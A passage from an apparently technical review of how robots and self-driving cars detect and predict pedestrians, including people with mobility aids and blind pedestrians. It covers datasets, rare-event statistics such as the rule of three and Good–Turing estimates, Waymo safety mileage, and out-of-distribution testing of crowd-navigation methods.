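| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4% | 52.2% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3% | 44.2% |
| Cane user | 8.8% | 14.0% |

A single category for everyone with a mobility aid would hide the difference between 72% and 9%. A cane is thin, and the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid, so the low score for cane users does not mean that the detectors missed them. A robot that made this mistake would still detect a person but would miss a sign that the person might be slow or unsteady. To separate the two errors, a tester could merge all nine categories into "person" and count how many cane users the detector still misses. Liu and colleagues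 do not report that figure.

They also tested trackers. In a session that supplied no training images, the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451 separate tracks instead of 35. In a session that supplied most of the training images, the best combination produced 34 instead of 17. The sessions also differed in camera position, so familiarity with the footage is only one possible reason for the gap. When a track breaks, the predictor loses the person's movement history, as happened in the Tempe crash.

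Staging probably does little harm to a test of wheelchair detection, since a wheelchair looks much the same whoever is sitting in it. It is a bigger problem for movement, because a student who has spent ten minutes in a wheelchair is unlikely to handle it like an experienced user, and would probably not think of rolling backwards with their feet. PMMA does not test trajectory prediction, and would be a poor source of training data for it.

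Other datasets include people who were not acting. For *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), Ni, Kühnel and Jiang recorded a working intersection with eight heat-sensing cameras in all four seasons and annotated 11,196 images. Their best detector reached an average precision of 89.1%, but the training and test images came from the same fixed cameras, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a moving robot in a new street.

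Ni and colleagues' measurements of crossing time may be more useful to a robot's planner. They calculated that, to give 95% of people enough time to cross, a signal would have to allow 5.8 seconds more for people with walking impairments than for the general population, 7.9 seconds more for visually impaired people, and 2.7 seconds more for people with luggage, pushchairs, bicycles or dogs. A robot that assumes an ordinary crossing time could set off while one of these people is still in its path.

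For indoor robots, the closest match is an older dataset of more than 17,000 images from hospitals and other public buildings, with separate labels for people in wheelchairs, on crutches and with walking frames. Both Ni and colleagues and the PMMA team discuss it.

### BlindWays: recording how blind people walk

*Text to Blind Motion* (Kim, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) presents BlindWays, a dataset of the recorded movements of ten blind people and one person with low vision. Each participant brought their own cane or guide dog and walked up to eight outdoor routes through a city while Google Maps gave spoken directions. They wore sensors on their bodies, with another on the mobility aid, and two researchers followed for safety.

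The routes included stairs, open spaces, kerbs with parked bicycles and a street with a rail track halfway across. Kim and colleagues explain that such places matter for prediction because many blind pedestrians do not face the road before stepping into it, which removes a cue that drivers and software may rely on. Some also veer in open spaces, where they have nothing to follow with a cane. The paper cites a 2021 Guardian report about a self-driving Toyota bus that hit a visually impaired athlete at the Paralympics.

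The finished dataset has 1,029 short recordings, totalling 2.8 hours, with written descriptions of what each person does. Kim and colleagues used it to test two kinds of model.

The first kind generates movement from a description, such as one of a blind man searching for a crossing button. The team trained these generators on BlindWays, on Motion-X, or on both. Motion-X is a 144-hour collection with no disabled participants. The team scored how far the generated movements as a group differed from real ones, and how far individual body parts were from their true positions. Lower scores are better in every column of the table, which gives figures for one of the two generators, HumanML3D.

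| Training data | Difference from real movement | Head error | Arm error | Mobility-aid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-X | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| BlindWays | 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Motion-X, then BlindWays | 8.6 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Training on less than three hours of relevant data produced more realistic movement and smaller arm and cane errors than training on the 144 hours in Motion-X. Head movements were worse, perhaps because Motion-X contains a greater variety of them. Training on both collections produced the largest arm and cane errors. Results for the second generator, MotionGPT, were much the same.

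The second kind of model is closer to what a robot does, because it receives half a second of movement and predicts the next 9.5 seconds. The best model had an average error of 0.45, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that assumes the person freezes. However, the model also received the written description, which annotators had produced after watching the video and which a robot on the street would not have. If the description mentions that the man takes three steps and turns, it gives the model part of the movement it is supposed to predict.

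The errors also seem to measure body posture rather than where the person goes. Someone walking at 1 metre per second covers 9.5 metres in the prediction window, yet the frozen baseline's final error was only 0.87. If that figure is in metres, the score must leave out most of the person's movement along the street. It would then measure how well a model predicts the swing of an arm or cane, but not how well it predicts whether the person will step in front of a robot.

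Kim and colleagues did not run the same prediction test on sighted walkers, so their results cannot show how much harder blind people are to predict. The results also don't test a detector, because sensors supplied the body positions. The team tried AlphaPose, a widely used program that estimates body positions from video, but it often failed on their footage. A robot with only a camera would face that problem before it could predict how a person will move.

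Taken together, these datasets cover detection much better than movement.

| Dataset | People recorded | Finding and labelling people | Tracking | Predicting movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | People in public-domain images | Yes | No | No |
| PMMA | Students acting as users of mobility aids | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Passers-by at an intersection | Yes | No | No |
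| BlindWays | 11 blind or low-vision people | No | No | Yes, mainly body posture |

None of them would test whether a model predicts the path of someone rolling backwards, or of a child who runs towards a robot.

### Arguments for and against targeted collection

The BlindWays result is the strongest practical argument for collecting more data on disabled people. It is also a reason for caution, because the benefit depended on the body part and mostly disappeared when the team combined the new data with a large general collection. Trewin and colleagues had anticipated the danger that data from the majority would outweigh data on disabled people. The detector studies provide little evidence on whether the new data helps, because the researchers did not compare the same detector trained with and without the new images.

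Moura points out that nobody can find differences in performance unless the dataset accurately identifies disabled people, which ACME's overhead paths do not.

Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, accept that a detector trained without wheelchair or scooter users is likely to miss them, though they report no test of this. They doubt that adding categories would solve the problem, because disability covers many conditions, some of them invisible, and a person's condition can change within a day. More categories would still leave people out, and collecting data for them might require more surveillance.

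The objection about categories is convincing if the aim is to represent disability as a whole. It is weaker for robot safety, because a robot only has to detect people and track how they are moving, whatever the reason they are slow. Labels such as "travels backwards" or "pauses halfway across" would be more useful to a predictor than "disabled", and would also apply to people who have no disability. These labels would not be enough for a fairness test, however, because a deaf pedestrian who does not hear a robot's warning sound may look like someone who is ignoring it, and only the pedestrian can say whether they could hear it.

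Privacy is the harder problem. Trewin and colleagues write that developers need data on disabled people, but that disclosing a disability can be dangerous. Moura adds that disabled people already face excessive surveillance, and that nobody should suffer for choosing to share less data.

Participants in the BlindWays dataset gave informed consent and received $50 an hour. The team obscured the faces of participants and passers-by in the videos so that strangers couldn't easily identify them. But with only 11 participants, an acquaintance might still recognise someone by their walk or guide dog.

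Ni and colleagues chose heat-sensing cameras partly because faces are hard to make out in the images. But their system still records that people are disabled, because it sorts everyone who crosses into categories such as "person with blindstick". They contrast it with an earlier system in which disabled people carried a special device that identified them to the traffic light. The device was inconvenient, but people could avoid being identified by leaving it at home.

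A reasonable compromise would be to use disability labels only in a test set of paid volunteers who report their own disabilities, and not in the software that runs on the street. Developers could then measure whether a robot fails more often with wheelchair users than with other people, without the robot recording every wheelchair it passes. The test set would be too small to train a detector from scratch, but it would show where more training data are needed.

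Using actors or simulated people avoids most of the privacy risk, but Moura argues that synthetic data should not replace better data on disabled people. PMMA illustrates why, since its volunteers could reproduce only what they already knew about using a wheelchair or cane.

Disabled people can contribute expertise as well as recordings. Blind advisers and mobility instructors helped Kim and colleagues choose the BlindWays routes. Moura wants disabled people, including those without technical credentials, to take part in design and outside audits. A wheelchair user on the design team could have told a robot company that stopping on a kerb ramp blocks the only way off the road. Propelling a wheelchair backwards came up in a single workshop of 40 people, though a team filming on a campus for a year might never see anyone do it.

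## The statistics of behaviour that has not been seen

If a team films a campus for a year and never sees anyone roll a wheelchair backwards, the behaviour can't be very common there, and statistics can put an upper limit on how common it might be. If a robot has passed many people without hitting any, the same reasoning puts an upper limit on how often it hits people, provided that future encounters resemble past ones.

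### A record with no failures

Suppose a robot has the same chance p of failing in every encounter, and that encounters are independent, so that one outcome does not affect another. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

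Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n independent encounters, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

To show a failure rate under one in a million, a robot needs about 3 million encounters without a failure. A fleet that meets 50,000 people a day could reach that number in 60 days, while a pilot that meets 1,000 a day would need more than eight years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters, and two raise it to 6.3 million. At least one failure is likely unless the robot's true failure rate is well below the target. Even at a true rate of one in 3 million, the robot has only a 37% chance of completing 3 million encounters without a failure.

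The rule also gives the number of encounters needed to observe a rare behaviour. If people do something once in 100,000 encounters, researchers need about 300,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 1.6 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times. The Bonn recordings contain 3,208 trajectories with a robot present. A behaviour that appears in none of them could still happen as often as once in about 1,070 encounters at the same sites, or 47 times a day for the larger fleet.

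A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety for any one rare behaviour than for encounters in general. Suppose the robot completes its 3 million encounters without a failure. If one person in 1,000 turns back at close range, the robot fails in fewer than 0.1% of those cases, at 95% confidence. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, the limit is 10%. For one that occurs once in a million, there is no useful limit, because a robot that failed every time would still have a 5% chance of a clean record.

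### Estimating what the record has missed

The rule of three works only for an event that someone has thought to look for. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, addresses behaviour that nobody has listed. If N₁ is the number of kinds of behaviour that occurred exactly once in n encounters, then

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/n

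If one encounter is removed from the record, its kind will be absent from the rest only if that kind occurred once. Removing each of the n encounters in turn therefore gives N₁ cases in which the removed encounter would have been new.

If 40 kinds occurred once each in 10,000 encounters, the estimated share of encounters of a kind missing from the record is 0.4%. The record's coverage, meaning the share of real encounters whose kind it contains, is therefore about 99.6%. At that coverage, a fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would start with about 200 a day of a missing kind. The estimate is not enough to determine whether those 200 belong to a few dozen missing kinds or to thousands, or whether any of them are dangerous.

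It also depends heavily on how finely someone sorts behaviour into kinds. The table uses invented counts for the same 10,000 encounters.

| How the encounters are sorted | Kinds that occurred once | Estimated share of unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on, stops, turns or approaches | 0 | 0% |
| Also by posture, speed and any mobility aid | 40 | 0.4% |
| Also by age, clothing, direction and companions | 2,500 | 25% |
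| Every encounter is its own kind | 10,000 | 100% |

A developer could get almost any estimate of unseen behaviour by changing the categories. A sensible rule is to group two encounters together only if the software handles them in the same way and the robot should respond in the same way. Under this rule, turning back for a glove and turning back for a phone count as one kind. A man who stops upright and a man who stops and crouches may be one kind for the predictor but two for the detector, so each stage needs its own count. A catch-all "other" category hides unfamiliar behaviours by counting many of them as one familiar kind. The estimate also requires labels for what individuals did, which most large pedestrian datasets lack.

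### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND on how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

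Real cars will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for tests that allow for failures. All the figures below assume 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it exists.

| What the test has to establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
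| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% better than people at avoiding deaths, the last test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended combining it with simulation and other methods, and adapting regulation as evidence comes in.

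Thomas (2016) gave an early reply in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He pointed out that comparing the cars with human drivers is valid only if both meet the same conditions equally often. A million miles on quiet suburban roads would be little evidence of how safely a car drives in a city centre.

A later message to the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Developers have other reasons for confidence before a car goes into service, and the message favours calculating how much driving adds to that confidence. Suppose earlier tests have left a developer 90% sure that a robot fails once in 10 million encounters, with a 10% chance that it fails once in a million. One million encounters without a failure would raise the 90% to about 96%. Someone who started at 50% would need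 about 3.4 million to become equally sure. The developer can justifiably rely on fewer encounters only if the initial 90% was justified. The message concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### What the mileage since then has settled

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. *Data*, a report on Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and died after another car hit him in the road. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes deaths whoever was at fault, so this one raises the required mileage to about 435 million. The benchmark also covers all American roads, including motorways, while Waymo's published comparison is limited to surface streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841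 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark. Waymo calculated the benchmark itself and adjusted it upwards for crashes that people do not report to the police, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according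 to Clubic.

This took far fewer miles than the 161 million in the table because the difference was so large. If a car's true injury rate is 80% below the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 8 million miles should be enough to detect an improvement. A comparison at 7.1 million miles had already found an 80% reduction, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to answer the original question for injuries but not for deaths. Kalra and Paddock were still right that the evidence would come after deployment, since Waymo gathered it with driverless cars already on public roads.

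The totals also cannot show which behaviours remain dangerous. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 its benchmark predicts. That is a large reduction even allowing for chance, but seven crashes are too few to tell whether the cars handle children who run out, people who turn back and wheelchair users equally well. Fleet mileage measures the sum over all behaviours in the formula for expected harm, but not the term for each behaviour. The public record does not yet provide that sum for sidewalk robots.

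### When fixing failures hardly helps

Developers usually respond to a failure by finding and correcting its cause. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that this may achieve very little. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
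|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds that appear in testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Very many | 1.01 million |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test, and their developers fix every kind that appears. The first car becomes almost free of surprises, but the second improves by only 1%. Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, because the rare kinds together account for most of the risk.

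The Good–Turing estimate could distinguish the two cars before the fixes, when their failure rates could not. In the first car's log, almost no kind of surprise occurs only once. In the second car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the next surprise has about a 99% chance of being of a new kind. An operator could run this check on its own records of near misses and emergency stops.

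Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the kinds of behaviour fall into five groups, where each group has ten times as many kinds as the one before and each kind is ten times rarer. Every group then contributes a fifth of the risk. Testing continues to expose new groups, but each one takes roughly ten times as much testing as the one before.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in 2018, and his example does not show which pattern real streets follow. The example also assumes that every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he doubts this, citing a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He now thinks developers will probably not solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future, and points out that ordinary things can combine into an unfamiliar situation. For example, a person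 holding a pole with a stop sign on it may be a pedestrian resting a hand or a construction worker directing traffic.

Passing the same tests repeatedly is also weak evidence of safety. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a system debugged until it passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find.

### The curse of rarity

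Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are hard to learn from because they are rare and because so many variables, such as weather, road layout and people's behaviour, can produce them. They do not see the shape of the tail as the main problem.

Their argument depends on how a neural network learns. At each step, the training software uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change the network's parameters to improve its performance. If one example in a million is safety-critical, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 contain none. The gradients from those batches carry no information about dangerous events, only random variation from ordinary ones.

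Liu and Feng prove a lower limit on how much noise this adds. If a share ρ of the data is safety-critical, the variance of a gradient calculated from all the data is at least 1/ρ times that of one calculated from the critical examples alone. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Making an event ten times rarer makes this lower limit ten times larger. Liu and Feng call the growth exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

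The result assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. The first is reasonable for their application, which trains simulated vehicles to cause trouble for a car under test. It is less convincing for a pedestrian predictor, which must also keep predicting ordinary walkers. A predictor trained only on people who turn back would predict that everyone turns back.

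They still have a good case that existing remedies fall short. Methods for unbalanced data usually work for ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the ratio for safety-critical events often exceeds a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

Liu and Feng suggest collecting or generating more examples of rare events, building models that reason better from limited data, and preventing dangerous situations from arising. In their 2022 preprint, they add that the examples should include near misses as well as crashes, so that a model can learn what successful avoidance looks like. Near misses are also more common than crashes, which makes them a practical source of data for robot operators.

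Later work has pursued the first of these suggestions. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that estimates when its competence is insufficient, asks for guidance, and learns selectively from the rare events that result. It reduced safety violations in simulation and in tests with a real mobile robot. Such a system makes better use of each rare event, but it still has to encounter the event or have someone produce it. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), there is also no standard way to check how much of the long tail is covered by generated events.

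### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The 2022 standard ISO 21448 gives developers of road vehicles a framework for this problem. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

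For known hazardous scenarios, the developer has to improve the system or restrict its use, then test it to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the developer has to search for them, for example through varied road tests and simulation, and treat those it finds as known. It must then argue that the risk from the rest is acceptably low, though the standard does not require proof that no unknown hazards exist. To support this argument, the developer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and a target for the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets it. Calculations like the rule of three help set the testing target.

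Developers can know about a behaviour without seeing the hazard it creates. Before the Tempe crash, Uber knew that people crossed mid-block but had apparently not recognised how its software could mishandle them.

Good–Turing estimates how often any unseen kind of behaviour will occur, harmless or not, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of failures, whether their causes are known or unknown. Neither measures the unknown hazardous group directly. To estimate its rate, a developer also needs the chance that the robot fails when it meets an unseen kind of behaviour. If 0.4% of encounters are of an unseen kind and the robot fails in 1% of those, a fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would average two such failures daily. To keep them below one per million encounters, the robot would have to fail in fewer than one in 4,000 encounters of an unseen kind. A developer cannot test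 this on the unseen behaviours themselves, but can approximate it by withholding some known behaviours from training and testing the robot on those.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the terminology of industry safety standards is poorly suited to driverless operation in an open world, because it emphasises specifically identified hazards and assumes a human supervisor. ISO 21448 does address unidentified hazards, but it was written for road vehicles, and a sidewalk-robot company would have to adopt it voluntarily.

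### Repeated people, new cities and new software

All these calculations treat encounters as independent draws from one unchanging source. On a sidewalk, the same commuters may pass the same robot every day. Suppose 3 million clean encounters came from 30,000 people who each met a robot 100 times. For a personal habit, such as propelling a wheelchair backwards, the relevant sample is the 30,000 people. By the rule of three, up to one person in 10,000 could then have a habit that the robot has never encountered, a hundred times the one in a million that the encounter count implies.

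Unusual events also come in clusters. When a school lets out, a parade begins or a power cut darkens the traffic lights, many robots face the same unfamiliar behaviour within minutes. Koopman and colleagues note that an operator who relies on catching near misses before they become accidents has to allow for such clusters. If a whole fleet meets a new situation at once, the operator has no time to learn from the first case.

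Moving a robot to another city changes the source of its data. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied how an insurer should combine Waymo's records from different places, using 648 crashes over 116 million miles in four urban areas. Three of those areas accounted for more than 90% of the miles. Jang's model gave a city's own crash record a weight of between 12% and 46% and based the rest of the estimate on the pooled data. If this holds for a car fleet with over 100 million miles, a delivery robot's clean record in one district is weak evidence of how safe it will be in another city.

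Software updates raise a similar problem. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. A fleet with 50,000 encounters a day that updates its software every 30 days collects only 1.5 million encounters per version. If the count restarted with each update, the fleet could never show a failure rate below one in 500,000. Restarting the count is about right for a new predictor but too strict for a small change to the route display. Data on what people do remains valid after an update more than data on failures does, although people also respond to changes in how the robot moves.

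### Responding safely without recognising the behaviour

The number of unseen behaviours would matter less if the robot did not have to recognise them. Koopman's 2018 talk describes a design with two parts. A complex component, which may use machine learning, proposes what to do. A much simpler checker uses a conservative definition of safe conditions and triggers a safety response when the robot is about to leave them. Engineers can verify the checker by conventional methods, and the design relies on it alone for safety.

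For a sidewalk robot, the checker could use distance and speed alone. A robot travelling at 6 km/h that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 1.2 metres to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.3 m/s covers another 1.5 metres while it stops. If the robot slows down whenever anyone is within 2.7 metres, it can stop before contact whether the person is turning back, dancing or rolling backwards. At 3 km/h, the distance falls to about 1.4 metres, so the robot can keep moving slowly past people in a crowd.

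This makes f(b), the chance of failure, low for many behaviours that nobody has listed, so an estimate of unseen kinds of behaviour is not an estimate of accidents. But the checker works only if the sensors detect that something is there, and Koopman regards perception as the hardest part to assure. A child running at 3 metres per second also needs more room than the calculation allows. The checker also treats a stationary robot as safe, but stationary robots were unsafe for the scooter user in West Hollywood and for the student whose kerb ramp one had blocked.

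## Test sets that differ from the training data on purpose

To measure how a robot handles unfamiliar situations, researchers test it on a place or dataset that its software was not trained on, remove one kind of behaviour from the training data, change how simulated people move, or pick out the rarest and hardest recordings.

The result is informative only if little else changes and no test material leaks into training.

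| Design | What changes | What should stay the same | How to prevent leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out a place or dataset | Streets, customs and often sensors | The prediction task and the scoring | Assign whole places to training or test, never single recordings |
| Hold out a behaviour | One manoeuvre, such as turning back | Places and sensors | Remove every example, including from data used to pretrain any component |
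| Change the simulated people | The rules by which they move | The area, the robot and its task | Finish training before introducing the new rules |
| Select the hardest recordings | The mix of cases | Places, sensors and scoring | Set the test recordings aside before training begins |

Test data can leak into training indirectly. If a developer tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best test score, the test set has in effect become part of the training.

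### Holding out a place or a dataset

Researchers can use the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings to test a model on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) trains on 70% of the data and tests on the rest to get an in-distribution score. For an out-of-distribution score, it uses the usual method of holding out one scene for testing and training on the others.

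Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, trained a robot's navigation software on 25 walking-tour videos from 12 cities and tested it on 19 videos from 17 other cities. The simulated robot reached its goal in 92.6% of test episodes and collided with a pedestrian in 3.7%. The streets and crowds were new to the navigation software, but the same program had extracted people's positions from both the training and test videos, so the test shows little about how the robot would cope with unfamiliar sensors.

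Organisers of prediction competitions usually keep the test answers secret so that nobody can train on them. But the test examples still share sensors, locations and selection rules with the training data, as Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) point out in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, so secrecy does not make the test OOD. To get a distribution shift, they used two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion, training models on one and testing them on the other. Both datasets come from road traffic, and the study is about predicting vehicles.

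The team first matched the two prediction tasks so that a larger error could not be due just to a longer forecast. It gave every model five seconds of past movement, had it predict the next 4.1 seconds, kept only the map features that both datasets contain, and scored one road user per scene.

The table gives the average error of EP-Q, the team's own model, when it makes a single prediction. The two cross-dataset figures are calculated from the changes in error that the paper reports.

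| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 m | 1.139 m |
| Waymo | 1.464 m | 0.821 m |

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt found that the model trained on Argoverse 2 did slightly better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, while the error of the model trained on Waymo rose by 78%. This surprised them, because the Waymo set has more than twice as many training examples. They suggest that the Waymo cases were easier to predict or the recordings less noisy.

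On the Argoverse 2 test, a model trained on Waymo had an error 0.30 metres (26%) higher than one trained on Argoverse 2. On the Waymo test, a model trained on Argoverse 2 had an error 0.32 metres (39%) higher than one trained on Waymo. Training on the other dataset therefore added about 0.3 metres of error on both tests, and much of the 78% rise seems to reflect a harder test. The comparison is rough because the training sets differ in size, but it shows why a shifted test needs a reference model trained on the shifted data.

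Models can also rank differently on a new dataset. When both models had trained on Waymo, the much larger QCNet slightly beat EP-Q on Waymo, with an error of 0.344 metres against 0.359, counting the best of six predictions. On Argoverse 2, EP-Q was ahead, at 0.611 metres against 0.695. Memory limits had forced the team to simplify QCNet's input scenes, which may have hurt its accuracy. However, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports reversals among models trained on Argoverse 2.

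*TrajFusionNet+* (2026), which predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road, shows how easily an experiment can change two things at once. Models trained on two sets of driving videos, PIE and JAAD, scored substantially lower on each set than models trained on that set alone. But the models trained on both sets also lacked the vehicle's speed as an input, because JAAD does not record it as a number, and this could explain some or all of the drop. The experiment is not an OOD test in any case, since the models had trained on both datasets.

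### Holding out a behaviour

Removing one manoeuvre from a dataset leaves the places and sensors unchanged, so any effect is easier to attribute to the behaviour. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) did this with Argoverse 1, an earlier set of road-traffic recordings. In separate experiments, they removed left turns, right turns, and paths with a top speed above the median. They trained a vehicle predictor on the rest and treated the removed manoeuvres as OOD in the test.

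De Vita and colleagues sorted the turns by adding up how sharply each path bends, counting left as positive and right as negative. As printed, the rule for one turning experiment removes every path with a total below +1, which would include straight driving because its total is close to zero. The speed rule removes about half the data by definition. They report that training became unstable after such large cuts and that the Argoverse results varied more between runs. Removing an equally large random sample as a control would separate the effect of the missing manoeuvre from the effect of having less data.

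The study tested whether a monitoring method could detect that manoeuvres removed from the training data were unfamiliar. Given one removed and one familiar case, the method rated the removed one as less familiar 70.3% of the time for left turns, 71.3% for right turns and 79.2% for high speeds, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures do not measure how much worse the predictor became at forecasting the removed manoeuvres.

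The equivalent test for the man who turns back for his glove would keep every recording of someone turning back out of the training data and use those recordings to test the robot. Because the behaviour is rare, there would be few test cases. If the recordings contain 12 such people and the robot handles all 12 correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

Testers can generate as many cases as they want in simulation. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) trains a robot in seven simulated scenarios, including crossing traffic and standing groups, and tests it in scenarios that were not used in training. But the pedestrians are unaware of the robot in training and react to it in the test, which probably makes the robot's job easier. A good score could therefore reflect the robot's skill in new scenarios or the pedestrians' reactions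 to it.

Such scores are easier to judge against a human baseline, since readers might otherwise assume that the right standard is 100%. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), a navigation benchmark, examined what happens when a pedestrian pauses unexpectedly. Human operators waited correctly 81.8% of the time, while the software models typically gave up on their target or moved into the person's space.

### Changing how simulated people move

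*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest worked example for robots moving among pedestrians. Each episode puts 20 simulated people and one robot in an area of 12 by 12 metres. The robot can move at up to 1 m/s and has 50 seconds to reach a goal without touching anyone. In training, the people follow ORCA, a set of rules by which each person picks a velocity that avoids the others, but they do not avoid the robot.

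After training, the team changed one aspect of the crowd at a time. In the first test, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s. In another, everyone followed the social-force model, which treats people as if they pushed one another away. In the last, people walked in tight groups. Each test had 1,250 episodes, and the team averaged the results of learned methods over three training runs.

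The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision. CrowdNav++ and SafeCrowdNav are earlier learned methods. Yao and colleagues' method keeps the robot further from people whose recent movement it predicted badly. They tested it with both a constant-velocity predictor and a learned predictor.

| Method | As in training | Some people rush | Social-force people | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
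| CrowdNav++ | 13.81% | 26.67% | 7.52% | 18.13% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 10.91% | 30.29% | 8.72% | 24.27% |
| Yao and colleagues, constant velocity | 3.73% | 12.75% | 1.39% | 5.41% |
| Yao and colleagues, learned predictor | 2.93% | 12.75% | 1.04% | 5.71% |

When some people rushed, the collision rate of CrowdNav++ rose by 12.9 percentage points, roughly doubling. The newer version with the learned predictor had a smaller rise of 9.8 points, but that more than quadrupled its collision rate.

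For someone choosing between the two methods for a crowd like this, the useful comparison is between the collision rates themselves, which are 128 per 1,000 episodes for the newer method and 267 for CrowdNav++. The relative change matters to someone who has only the familiar test and wants to forecast performance elsewhere, because they would underestimate the newer method's collisions by a factor of 4.4. The newer method's relative lead also shrank. CrowdNav++ had 4.7 times as many collisions on the familiar test and 2.1 times as many in this crowd.

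The learned predictor had a small advantage over constant velocity in the familiar crowd and none when people rushed. This difference may mean little, because it was small compared with the variation between training runs. For CrowdNav++ with groups, for example, the standard deviation across the three runs was 15.2 percentage points, almost as much as the average collision rate, so a single run could have given a much better or much worse result.

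### A shift can make the test easier

Every method in the table had fewer collisions with social-force people than with the ORCA people it had trained on. Yao and colleagues compared the two crowds and found that ORCA people turned more sharply and came closer to one another, which suggests that the robots did better because they had trained on the harder crowd.

The paper says that all methods did better, but its results include an exception. One baseline used social-force rules to steer the robot itself, and the share of episodes in which it reached its goal fell from 15.60% to 12.08%. Its collision rate also fell, from 21.44% to 6.72%. The robot was safer by this measure because it ran out of time more often, in 81.20% of episodes instead of 62.96%.

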